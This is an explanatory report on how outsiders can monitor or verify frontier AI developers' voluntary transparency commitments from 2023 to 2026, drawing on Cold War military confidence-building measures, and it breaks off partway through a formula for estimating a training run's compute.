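# Verifying voluntary transparency commitments among frontier AI developers

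## What AI developers have promised to disclose

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Since 2023, these companies and some smaller ones have made transparency commitments, which are voluntary public promises to disclose information or give outsiders access. The promises range from publishing a test report with each new product to a developer giving another firm's staff the same access as its own employees.

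A checker is anyone outside the developer who tests whether it keeps a commitment, such as a rival, an auditor, an evaluator or a government office. Often a checker can only monitor, which means collecting evidence over time on whether the developer does what it promised. Verification is more demanding because it requires judging whether a specific claim is true from evidence that the developer could not easily falsify. How much a checker can monitor or verify depends on what the developer promised and how its models are made.

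### How developers make a frontier model

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions or more. The weights start out random, so the output is noise. During pretraining, the developer's software feeds the model trillions of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After weeks or months of training on thousands of specialised chips, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers guard them closely.

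Later stages make the raw model useful. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, such as fixing a faulty program. A person, software or another model grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Any computation that sets or changes the weights, in first training or afterwards, counts as a training run. Running a model to produce outputs is called inference. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference because the model has to produce its attempts before they can be graded.

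Engineers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during a training run. Checkpoints let the engineers resume after a hardware failure, and each one is also a working model that people can run or test. One product name can therefore cover many sets of weights, and an outside tester who worked on a checkpoint from March may not have tested the model customers get in May.

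Developers commonly use a new model in-house before releasing it. Staff use it to write code, run experiments and help develop the next model. The developer can then release the model by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers send requests, so that customers see the outputs but not the weights. Alternatively, it can publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight release).

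Compute is the computing power that all of this uses. People in the field measure the size of a training run in total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. First training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb. A model with 100 billion weights that reads 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 10,000 chips would finish the job in about 17 days. These numbers are illustrative, but a run of that size ties up a warehouse of expensive chips, and the electricity to power them, for weeks, which is why people who want to check developers' promises often focus on compute.

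### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A second version of the text followed in September. By November 2024, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability had also signed, bringing the total to 16.

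The main promise of disclosure is the sixth of eight items in the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Companies will "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". A report should cover the safety evaluations the company ran, the weaknesses that affect appropriate use, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A company need only publish what it can responsibly disclose about dangerous capabilities, and presumably it decides what that is. The signatories also agreed to describe their safety procedures in these reports and to set up or join a forum for sharing information about risks. Ee and O'Brien note that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched such a body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the July announcement, without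 the other three July signatories.

A company's duty to report on a model begins when it releases the model publicly, so models it uses only in-house are exempt, however capable they are.

The promise is narrower still because it covers only certain models, which the July and September versions define differently. The July commitments covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could release its best model yet and owe no report if a rival already had a stronger one. The September text covers models that are more powerful overall than the most advanced one the company itself has produced. This is better, but because the text uses "produced" rather than "released", a company with a stronger model in internal use could, read literally, release a weaker one and owe no report. An outsider who did not know about the internal model could not tell whether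 a missing report broke the promise. Neither version includes a measure of "more powerful".

Ee and O'Brien also point out that the companies did not explain how test results would affect the decision to release a model, or promise that outside experts would test the version to be released rather than an earlier checkpoint that might still change.

The text of the commitments does not make anyone responsible for checking compliance. The companies made their promises to the White House and, through it, to the public, and intended them to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, a term that does not depend on who is president. Yet when FedScoop asked all 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep to the commitments, only a handful publicly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Such silence leaves it unclear which promises are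 still in force, which a checker needs to know before assessing whether a company is keeping them, though it does not show that the company has dropped any.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments secured from 16 companies, date from 21 May 2024, the first day of an international summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists a more international group of companies than the American commitments. Nine are from the United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai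 joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

The signatories' first promise was that each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set out what level of severe risk the company considered intolerable and what it would do if it reached that level. Anyone can check online whether a company has published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. That leaves eight signatories without one a month after the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai.

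The companies made looser promises about disclosing their conduct after that. Paragraph VII commits them to "public transparency on the implementation" of the other commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. Each company judges for itself whether an exception applies. It should still share the details it withholds from the public with "trusted actors", including its home government, "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII commits companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

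The Seoul text covers earlier stages of a model's development than the 2023 commitments do. Signatories are to assess risks before deployment and, again "as appropriate", "before and during training". Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers this paragraph alongside the promise to share details with trusted actors. Together they imply that a government could learn something about a model while it is still in training, but they do not specify what it would learn or when.

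One sentence in the definitions comes close to a provision for checking: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." It does not specify who should be able to do this. A company engineer with all the test results might do it easily, while an outsider with only the published framework could not. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. The promise to publish changes is easier to test, because anyone who keeps the old version can compare it with the new one.

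### The arrangements of 2026

The White House and Seoul texts mostly contain promises to publish. The newer arrangements focus more on access, which some developers had begun to grant before 2026. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test major new models before and after release. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let officials evaluate new models before release through the institute's successor, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August, a wider group including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accepted a voluntary framework for government review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that developers may hand over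 a model for up to 30 days before release, in a state as close to launch-ready as possible. The framework appears to cover only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. The company's own employees would apparently have limited access to the model during the review, so the framework would also affect internal use, which earlier proposals had often missed.

The government can at least check compliance with this framework. The public is in a worse position than with the earlier commitments because the administration decided not to publish the framework. Outsiders do not know which models it covers or what would count as a breach, and one of Nolan's sources said the key terms had no clear definition even for the companies present.

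In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes it as the first embedded third-party evaluation in the field and reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was interested in a similar arrangement. Embedded evaluators are also a means of verification, and could in principle see training runs, internal use and unreleased checkpoints that no published report covers. How much they can establish depends on the terms of their access. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products.

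Two weeks later, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows an executive order of the same day, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. Both companies had joined the commitments of 2023 and 2024.

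Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces the four layers of control and audit to which the companies agreed:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to models breaking into computer systems;
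2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended";
4. an independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

The third layer goes beyond the 2023 text, under which outsiders tested models but nobody audited the company's controls. Its wording is weaker than it first looks, because an auditor who asks whether controls operate as intended is measuring the company against its own design, and a weak control that works as designed would pass. The National Law Review notes that the signatories left out auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods, publication of the results, penalties, and any federal agency to supervise compliance. Each company picks and pays its own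 auditor, and the audit report goes to the company's board. Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026. According to the White House's account of the meeting, carried by the broadcaster CNA, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor might apply. The public is certain to see only one of these steps, the announcement of a process.

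| Commitment | Companies | Made to | What an outsider should receive | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July and September 2023 | 7, later 16 | US government and public | A report with each public release in scope | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | UK and Korean governments and public | A safety framework, notice of changes, an account of any outside involvement | None; home governments may receive more detail |
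| Pre-release review, August 2026 | Several, under unpublished terms | US government | Government: the model itself. Public: nothing | US officials |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic; OpenAI interested | Public, by announcement | Evaluators: access like an employee's | Accenture, at Anthropic |
| Accord, September 2026 | 6 | US president and public | Auditor: enough to assess the controls. Public: no report promised | An auditor of the company's choice, and its own board |

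It is fairly simple to check whether a company has published a framework or hired an auditor by the end of December. It is much harder to establish from outside whether the auditor saw the strongest model the company has, whether a risk assessment took place during training, or whether the company carried out a large training run without disclosing it. Which of these promises can an outsider check, and using what evidence?

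## Acts that can be checked and intentions that cannot

Most of the promises in these texts are about acts, such as hiring an auditor. Others depend on what a company's leaders intend to do and why. For example, "We will pause if the risk is unacceptable" depends on a decision the leaders have not yet made and on their own view of what is acceptable, and they can change their minds without telling anyone.

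Suppose a developer promises to tell a government office 30 days before it starts any very large training run. The office can monitor this promise by logging the notices it receives and comparing them with news of finished data centres and new models. If it finds no missing notice, the developer may have kept its promise, or the office may have lacked the evidence to detect a violation. To verify the claim "we started no large run in March", the office needs stronger evidence, such as readings from electricity meters that the developer does not control. Neither monitoring nor verification requires the office to find out whether the developer wanted to keep its promise.

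Courts infer intentions from letters and conduct, and spies sometimes learn them by stealing plans. But courts can compel witnesses to testify and usually rule after the damage is done, and intelligence agencies can rarely show their evidence to others. Someone checking a voluntary promise has no such powers, so it makes sense to word the promise to depend as little as possible on intentions. European governments tried to word promises about their armies this way in the last years of the Cold War.

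### The Stockholm and Vienna Documents

An army on a large exercise can look much like an army about to attack. In 1975 the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), including the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, agreed in the Helsinki Final Act on confidence-building measures to make a fatal misreading less likely. Such measures are agreed exchanges of information or visits that lower mistrust without limiting what either side may do. The states promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was voluntary, and the Soviet Union promised notice only of manoeuvres on its territory within 250 kilometres of its European borders.

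The same states met in Stockholm in January 1984 to agree on something firmer. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, an argument about what the conference was for took up most of the first eighteen months. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred general declarations, while NATO wanted concrete measures. The finished text has both. In one part the states reaffirm at length that they will refrain from the threat or use of force, which is a statement of intention. The rest sets out what they must announce, when, and to whom. (The mandate required them to finish by 19 September 1986, so the delegates stopped the conference clock that evening and adopted the text on 22 September.)

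The Vienna Document of 1990 built on the Stockholm rules, and the participating states have revised it several times, most recently in 2011. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) gives its current thresholds, which are lower than those in the Stockholm rules.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
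| Size that requires an invitation to observers | None; voluntary | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections a state must accept each year | None | 3 | 3 |

Landings from the sea and parachute assaults have lower thresholds, and the Vienna Document also counts armoured vehicles and artillery.

Under the Stockholm rules, a state gives written notice of a notifiable exercise 42 days ahead. The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) lists what the notice must contain, including the exercise's general purpose, dates, area and level of command, and the numbers of troops, divisions, tanks and heavy guns taking part. By 15 November, each state also sends the others a calendar of its notifiable exercises for the coming year. It may not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless the calendar lists it, or one with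 more than 75,000 unless it announced the exercise a year before that calendar was due. These two rules stop a state from surprising its neighbours with a very large exercise, but they do not limit its size.

Each of the other states may send two observers to an exercise above the higher threshold. The host gives them a map and daily briefings and takes them to see the main combat units, but may keep them out of restricted sites. The observers are there to confirm that the exercise matches the notice and is "non-threatening in character".

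A state that suspects another of breaking the rules can request an inspection by naming an area and giving its reasons. The other state must reply within 24 hours and let up to four inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors have 48 hours in the area, on the ground or in the air, and their government sends its report to every participating state. The host cannot refuse, and a dispute over the reasons does not delay the visit. No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. Setting this quota in advance settled the kind of question that had stalled talks about a full nuclear test ban in the early 1960s.

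The last big dispute between East and West was over where to set the threshold. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that NATO gave way and accepted higher figures than it had wanted, and that its military advisers did not expect this to make much difference. The figure of 13,000 was therefore a compromise, and nobody claimed that an exercise of 12,900 was harmless. Like the developers' promises, the agreement was only politically binding, so no court could enforce it.

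### The argument for watching acts

The reasoning behind these rules, which people who want notice of large training runs often borrow, has three premises:

1. The trigger for a notice is a quantity that outsiders can observe.
2. An activity large enough to reach the trigger leaves traces.
3. A departure from what a state declared is informative, whatever the motive.

If all three hold, outsiders can monitor the arrangement without knowing what anyone intends. Notice may be missing because a general is hiding an invasion or because a clerk forgot to send the form, and an inspector does not have to work out which.

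Anyone can count soldiers in principle, but states must also agree on which soldiers belong to one exercise. The Stockholm text applies to troops "in the same exercise activity" under a single operational command, so a state that treats one large exercise as several small ones may owe no notice of any of them. NATO accuses Russia of doing this. For the exercise Zapad 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number that obliges a host to invite observers. About 10,200 of them were to exercise in Belarus. Russia gave no notice for its own territory, saying that the number there was far too small. NATO (2017) replied that exercises under way in every Russian military district that week formed a single strategic exercise.

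NATO is a party to the dispute, but its table of Russia's annual exercises from 2008 to 2017 includes Russia's own figures. All six exercises in the western and southern districts, where the Vienna Document applies, had declared totals below 13,000, the threshold for inviting observers. Three of the four in the central and eastern districts, where it does not apply, had declared totals between 20,000 and 100,000. The threshold seems to have influenced either the declarations or the exercises themselves. The figures alone cannot rule out that Russia kept the exercises small to avoid observers, which a state may legitimately do. For the 2008 exercise near Georgia, however, a Russian general told a newspaper that the figures were "officially underestimated" to avoid inviting observers. A rule about training runs above a set amount of compute would have the same weakness if developers could count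 one run as several.

The Stockholm text exempts a state from giving 42 days' notice of an exercise that it springs on its own troops without warning. The state need only announce the exercise when the troops set off, and it must invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. The exemption makes sense, since armies need to practise for surprises. But while a foreign observer can see what triggers the notice rule, they can hardly establish whether the exemption applies, because that depends on what the troops knew beforehand. Russia came to rely on such snap exercises after 2013. NATO cites Russia's chief of staff as reporting 24 large ones by November 2017, some with about 150,000 troops, and The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* puts the number at 43.

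The second premise, that large activities leave traces, is easier to accept. Nobody doubted that Zapad 2017 took place, but the traces were much poorer evidence of its size. Before it began, Western analysts' estimates ran as high as 100,000 troops. The Strategist concluded from open sources that about 48,000 took part, and NATO reported estimates of 60,000 to 70,000, with about 12,000 of them in Belarus. The Arms Control Association later reported that Western governments had conceded the true number was probably closer to the official one. NATO replied that signatories should not have to estimate one another's exercises at all, which is a fair complaint about Russia. But an outsider who can guess an exercise's size only to within a factor of several cannot enforce a threshold of 13,000 troops without closer access. This is why the Stockholm negotiators added observers and inspections to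 the notices.

As for the third premise, a departure from the calendar is certainly evidence about whether an outsider can rely on the calendar, but it may be weak evidence about what comes next. A rational observer who sees an unannounced build-up should multiply the odds of an attack by the probability of the build-up if the state planned an attack, divided by its probability if the state were only bluffing or training. If a secretive state would behave the same way in either case, the ratio is one and the odds don't change. The states also allowed for changes to the calendar, and for extra exercises, which were to be "as few as possible". The more often states make such changes for ordinary reasons, the weaker each one is as evidence of a planned attack.

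Compliance is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, although a breach can warn outsiders that something is. Russia's 2008 exercise officially involved 8,000 troops, which was below every threshold. It ended on 2 August, but the troops stayed near the border, and by NATO's account about 40,000 soldiers entered Georgia five days later.

### Russia's build-up around Ukraine

Under the Vienna Document, a state worried by another's troops can ask for an explanation, and the other has 48 hours to give one. If the answer is unsatisfactory, they can call a meeting, first between themselves and then with all 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE, formerly the CSCE).

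In April 2021, several states asked Russia to explain why it was massing troops near Ukraine. The Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE* records that Russia replied on 9 April that it was not conducting any significant military activity that it had to report. Most of the troops then returned to their bases, though American intelligence said much of the equipment stayed behind. The troops began to gather again in November.

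Ukraine made a new formal request on 11 February 2022. The deadline passed without a reply, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request*. Russia circulated a letter a few hours later, but Ukraine refused to count it as an answer because it was late and had no substance, the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne reported. The head of Russia's delegation told the Russian state news agency TASS that the troop movements were regular combat training. Russia's foreign ministry said that Russia would not attend the meetings either, since nothing required notice, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*.

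The meetings went ahead without Russia. On 18 February, six days before Russia invaded, Ukraine estimated the Russian force around it at 126,500 to 150,000 troops, according to the official record, the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum* (2022). The United States estimated 169,000 to 190,000, a total that also included Russian National Guard units and Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine. Even the lowest figure is 14 times the Vienna Document's threshold for notice. The American delegation said it was neither credible nor possible that such a force fell below the thresholds.

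This was in one way an easy case for the argument about observable acts. The quantity was so far above the trigger that disagreements over the exact count did not matter, and Canada could point to open-source satellite images that showed the build-up continuing while Russia was announcing withdrawals. Before the invasion, other governments could say with confidence that Russia was not keeping to the Vienna Document. The request, the late letter and Russia's absence from the consultations of 16 February, which 44 states attended, created a dated public record of its refusal to explain.

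But they wanted to know whether Russia would attack, and they did not learn this from the procedure. Russia had given much the same reply in April 2021, when no invasion followed. Canada praised Ukraine for seeking clarity on Russia's "strategic intent", which a state planning an attack has the most reason to hide. The United States claimed to know some of Russia's plans, including a scheme to stage a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext. Its evidence came from secret sources, so most of the states in the room had to decide whether to believe it. The warning of an invasion turned out to be right, which shows that intentions can sometimes be known, but not by means that everyone can check.

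Inspections did not help either. Since 2020 many states had stopped hosting them, citing the pandemic, and on 18 February Romania was still urging Russia to reopen its territory. States had no right to refuse an inspection, but in practice Russia could keep inspectors out, and the other states had no agreed penalty to impose. Canada also complained that Russia kept inspecting other countries while giving as little as possible at home.

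The rules exist to prevent wars that start because one side misreads the other. They cannot stop a war that one side has chosen, so their failure to stop one does not make them useless. A developer's notices likewise could not change the mind of a company that had decided to race. They could still reassure rivals who would each slow down if they knew the others were doing so, and they could reveal fairly quickly that a company had stopped cooperating.

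### From armies to AI companies

In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures that might suit foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. People from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society took part. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues published the results in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They worried mainly about states, and in particular that models might cause accidents, help to spread weapons or lead one government to misread another. They expected private companies to carry out many of the measures, because those companies make most of the models.

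The workshop proposed:

- crisis hotlines;
- sharing information about incidents;
- system cards, which are documents that describe a model's tests and known weaknesses, and similar reports;
- watermarks and other ways to show where a piece of content came from;
- joint exercises, in which several parties attack a model to find its flaws or play through a crisis on paper;
- sharing datasets and evaluations.

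Shoker and colleagues mention observers at military exercises as a precedent, but their list has no heading for advance notice of a training run. Most of the items concern what a developer shares once it has a model, a test or an incident to report. One of their own arguments may explain the gap. They observe that research on a model's safety is separate enough from research on its performance for companies to share the safety research and keep the performance research private. The start of a large training run is information about performance that would be useful to a rival.

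They also see it as an advantage that such measures are voluntary and easy to change, because parties who would never sign a treaty may accept them and build up to firmer rules later. They acknowledge that this also makes the measures easy to drop, and the silence of most White House signatories after the 2024 election shows that this can happen without any announcement.

The comparison with armies is weaker in other ways. In the Stockholm text, states recognised that they would also use "national technical means", such as satellites, to check on one another, so a notice was never the only evidence. The public has no comparable way to check a data centre. A satellite image may show that the building exists and has power, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A count of 300 tanks also means the same thing for any army, but developers have no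 common measure of a "more powerful" model.

The wording of a promise therefore matters a great deal. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) is a report on how developers could back up what they say about their systems. It defines a verifiable claim, roughly, as a statement precise enough for evidence and argument to bear on how likely it is to be true. "Before release we ran these tests on this model and got these results" meets this standard, while "We take safety seriously" is too vague to meet it. The standard is weaker than verification, since evidence that a developer supplies about itself can make a claim more likely to be true.

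### What public evidence could settle about the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how well companies had kept the eight White House commitments of 2023. They turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 signatories on what each had publicly disclosed about its behaviour.

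OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The companies did particularly badly on the promise to protect model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%, close to the average across all the commitments. The low average on security therefore comes from the 11 zeros, and how to interpret it depends on what a zero means.

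A zero could mean that a company protected its weights poorly, or that it protected them well but published nothing the rubric could count. Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about security, because a detailed account of their defences would help a thief. Some signatories may also build mainly on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to guard, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments take account of complicated AI supply chains. High scores need similar care, because a company that describes its practices fully will score well even if the description makes them sound better than they are.

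The study is therefore better evidence about what companies disclose than about what they do. It is still useful, because these were supposed to be transparency commitments, and more than two years after the first companies signed, an outsider with a careful rubric could not tell whether most of the companies were keeping one particular commitment of the eight. Wang and colleagues similarly want companies that make public commitments to say how they are meeting them, without waiting to be asked and in a form that others can verify.

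### Three questions for a checker

A scoring guide for public documents can only go so far, and a checker who gets inside a company needs to know what to look for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the clearest breakdown. Theirs is a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not been through peer review, and they wrote it for governments that want to check on one another. It covers only large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of AI chips in use for months. The questions apply just as well to a company's promise:

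- Is the declaration true?
- Is it complete?
- Does the declared activity have the property that the developer claims for it?

A developer might report one large training run in May, give its size and the kind of data it used, and add that the resulting model cannot give serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. To find out whether the report of the run is true, a checker needs evidence that the run used roughly the stated compute and data, and that it produced this model and no other. Whether the report is complete depends on everything else the developer did in May. Baker and colleagues divide the problem of completeness into unreported work in data centres that the checker knows about and work in data centres that the developer has hidden. To test the claim about weapons, someone has to examine the model itself.

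A developer might describe its May training run accurately but omit a larger one in June. Or it might declare every run truthfully but be mistaken about what its models can do. Russia's account of its Zapad 2017 military exercise was open to challenge on accuracy, completeness and purpose. Western analysts doubted the number of troops, NATO said that Russia had left out related exercises elsewhere, and outsiders could not establish whether the exercise was "strictly defensive", as the Russian defence ministry claimed. NATO pointed out that the supposed terrorists in the scenario were strong enough to hold off armoured forces and aircraft for three days.

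The completeness of a disclosure is usually the hardest thing to establish, because no single record proves that something did not happen. The checker has to account for all the computing power a developer could have used. Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence that could help, from security features in the chips to whistleblowers. They think the methods that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined cheat could evade the technical ones until researchers have made a lot of progress.

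The question about properties tends to bring intentions back in, because "defensive" and "for safety research only" both partly describe a purpose. A property is easier to check if a test can measure it, such as a score below some level on a named set of tasks. But a dangerous model can still pass a poor test, and Baker and colleagues warn that it takes a separate analysis to show that the technical rule serves the policy behind it.

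The promise to pause if the risk is unacceptable combines all of these difficulties. If a company never pauses, its models may never have reached that level of risk, or its leaders may have decided to accept a higher level. Outsiders could not tell which had happened. The company could make the promise much easier to check by naming the test, the score that triggers a pause, who runs the test, which work stops and within how many days. A checker would still need to confirm that the work had stopped, which raises the question of completeness again. The table is ordered from promises that can be checked against public documents to the one that depends most on a company's judgement.

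| Promise | Evidence a checker needs | What could still mislead the checker |
|---|---|---|
| "We will publish a safety framework by this date" | The published document | Nothing about publication; the framework may be weak |
| "We will publish any change to our framework" | Saved copies of earlier versions | Changes in practice that leave the text alone |
| "We will publish a report on each new significant model" | A list of releases, the reports, and a definition of "significant" | A stronger model in internal use that changes which releases count |
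| "We will let outsiders test each model before release" | The testers' account, and proof that they tested the version on sale | A later checkpoint replaces the one they tested |
| "An external auditor will assess our controls" | The auditor's name, terms of access and findings | A narrow brief, or an auditor who depends on the company for business |
| "We will assess risks during training" | Dated test records, the checkpoints tested, and interviews with staff | Records that the developer wrote or selected afterwards |
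| "We will protect our model weights from theft" | A confidential security inspection | A weakness outside the systems that the inspectors saw |
| "We will notify you of training runs above a set size" | The notices, and an account of all the developer's large-scale computing | A run split into smaller parts, or chips that nobody declared |
| "We will pause if the risk is unacceptable" | A trigger fixed in advance, the test results, and proof that the work stopped | Leaders who revise what they call unacceptable |

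## Advance notice of large training runs

European states give one another 42 days' notice of large military exercises. AI developers could do the same for large training runs, though none of the published commitments of 2023 to 2026 requires it. A developer that gives notice is not asking for permission. It tells named parties what it is about to do and then does it. A usable promise has to settle five things:

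- the trigger, meaning the size of run that requires a notice;
- the contents of the notice;
- the recipient, which could be the public, a government office or some other trusted body;
- the timing;
- the duty to update, meaning which changes of plan the developer must report, and how soon.

Most drafters have chosen compute as the trigger for advance notice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it interprets the AI Act, give two reasons for using it. Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number. Developers also allocate chips before a large run starts, so they can tell by then whether they will cross a threshold. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but developers cannot test a model's abilities before they train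 it.

Early notice gives the recipient more time to prepare, but the developer's plans are more likely to change afterward. A scheme with an early deadline therefore needs stricter rules for updating the notice.

### What to disclose, and to whom

Belfield lists eight things a company could disclose before a frontier training run. He expects disclosure to take little extra work, because a company planning such an expensive run already has all this information.

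The first proposed disclosure is a training run's expected start and end dates. Testers who know when training will finish can keep staff free to test the model, and government security experts can help protect the run from spies. But rivals could estimate the release date and bring their own launches forward.

A government could use the expected FLOP to determine whether the run crosses a legal threshold and to roughly estimate its energy use. Competitors could also learn something about the company's finances from the figure, since compute is a large part of a model's cost.

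The company would describe its training data without handing it over. Belfield particularly wants to know whether the data includes biological sequences, which might help a model assist with weapons, and what the company has done to stop outsiders from planting harmful material. Companies guard their datasets because good data gives them an advantage. Critics also allege that more openness would reveal copyrighted works and give the copyright owners evidence for lawsuits.

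The company would then predict how capable the model will be and whether it will approach any risk threshold in the company's safety framework.

The entry on the computing cluster covers its location, owner, main energy source and total computing power. These details would help reassure a government that nobody is carrying out a frontier run on its territory without its knowledge. Publishing the location might help attackers, but Belfield doubts that companies can keep it secret for long, since gas turbines and power connections are often visible in satellite images.

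Belfield does not say whether the dates, FLOP, data and expected capability should go to the public or only to trusted bodies such as the company's home government. For each, he compares the commercial cost with the benefit to society but does not decide which is greater. He does say that only trusted bodies should receive the full details of the cluster if publishing them would increase risk.

The other three items are easier to divide between the public and the government. The company could publish how it will watch for dangerous abilities during training, except for details that would expose a weakness to attackers. It would tell the public only that it considers its security sufficient, and give the government the details. It could also publish the names of the internal and external testers, their resources and how many weeks they will have, because companies usually name the testers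 in their reports after training.

The items that Belfield leaves open are also the most useful to a checker, because they constrain one another. Chips and dates imply an amount of compute. Compute and data imply roughly how capable the model should be, through scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as developers add compute and data. If the figures do not fit together, the recipient has a reason to ask questions. Belfield thinks consistency can give others confidence in the figures, though a dishonest developer could easily invent a consistent set.

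A sensible compromise would be for developers to give the government the exact dates, FLOP, data description and site. The public would learn that a run above the threshold will start in a given quarter, and who will test the model. Rivals would learn little about costs or release dates, and the government could still compare the figures.

### Counting the size of a run

A developer can estimate a run's compute from the model or from the hardware. The estimate from the model uses the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token:

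C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the total FLOP, P the number of weights (also called parameters) and D the number of training tokens. When the model predicts a token, each weight takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. The formula suits dense models, which use every weight to process every token. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, P should be the number of weights used per token.

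The estimate from the hardware is:

C = N × L × H × U

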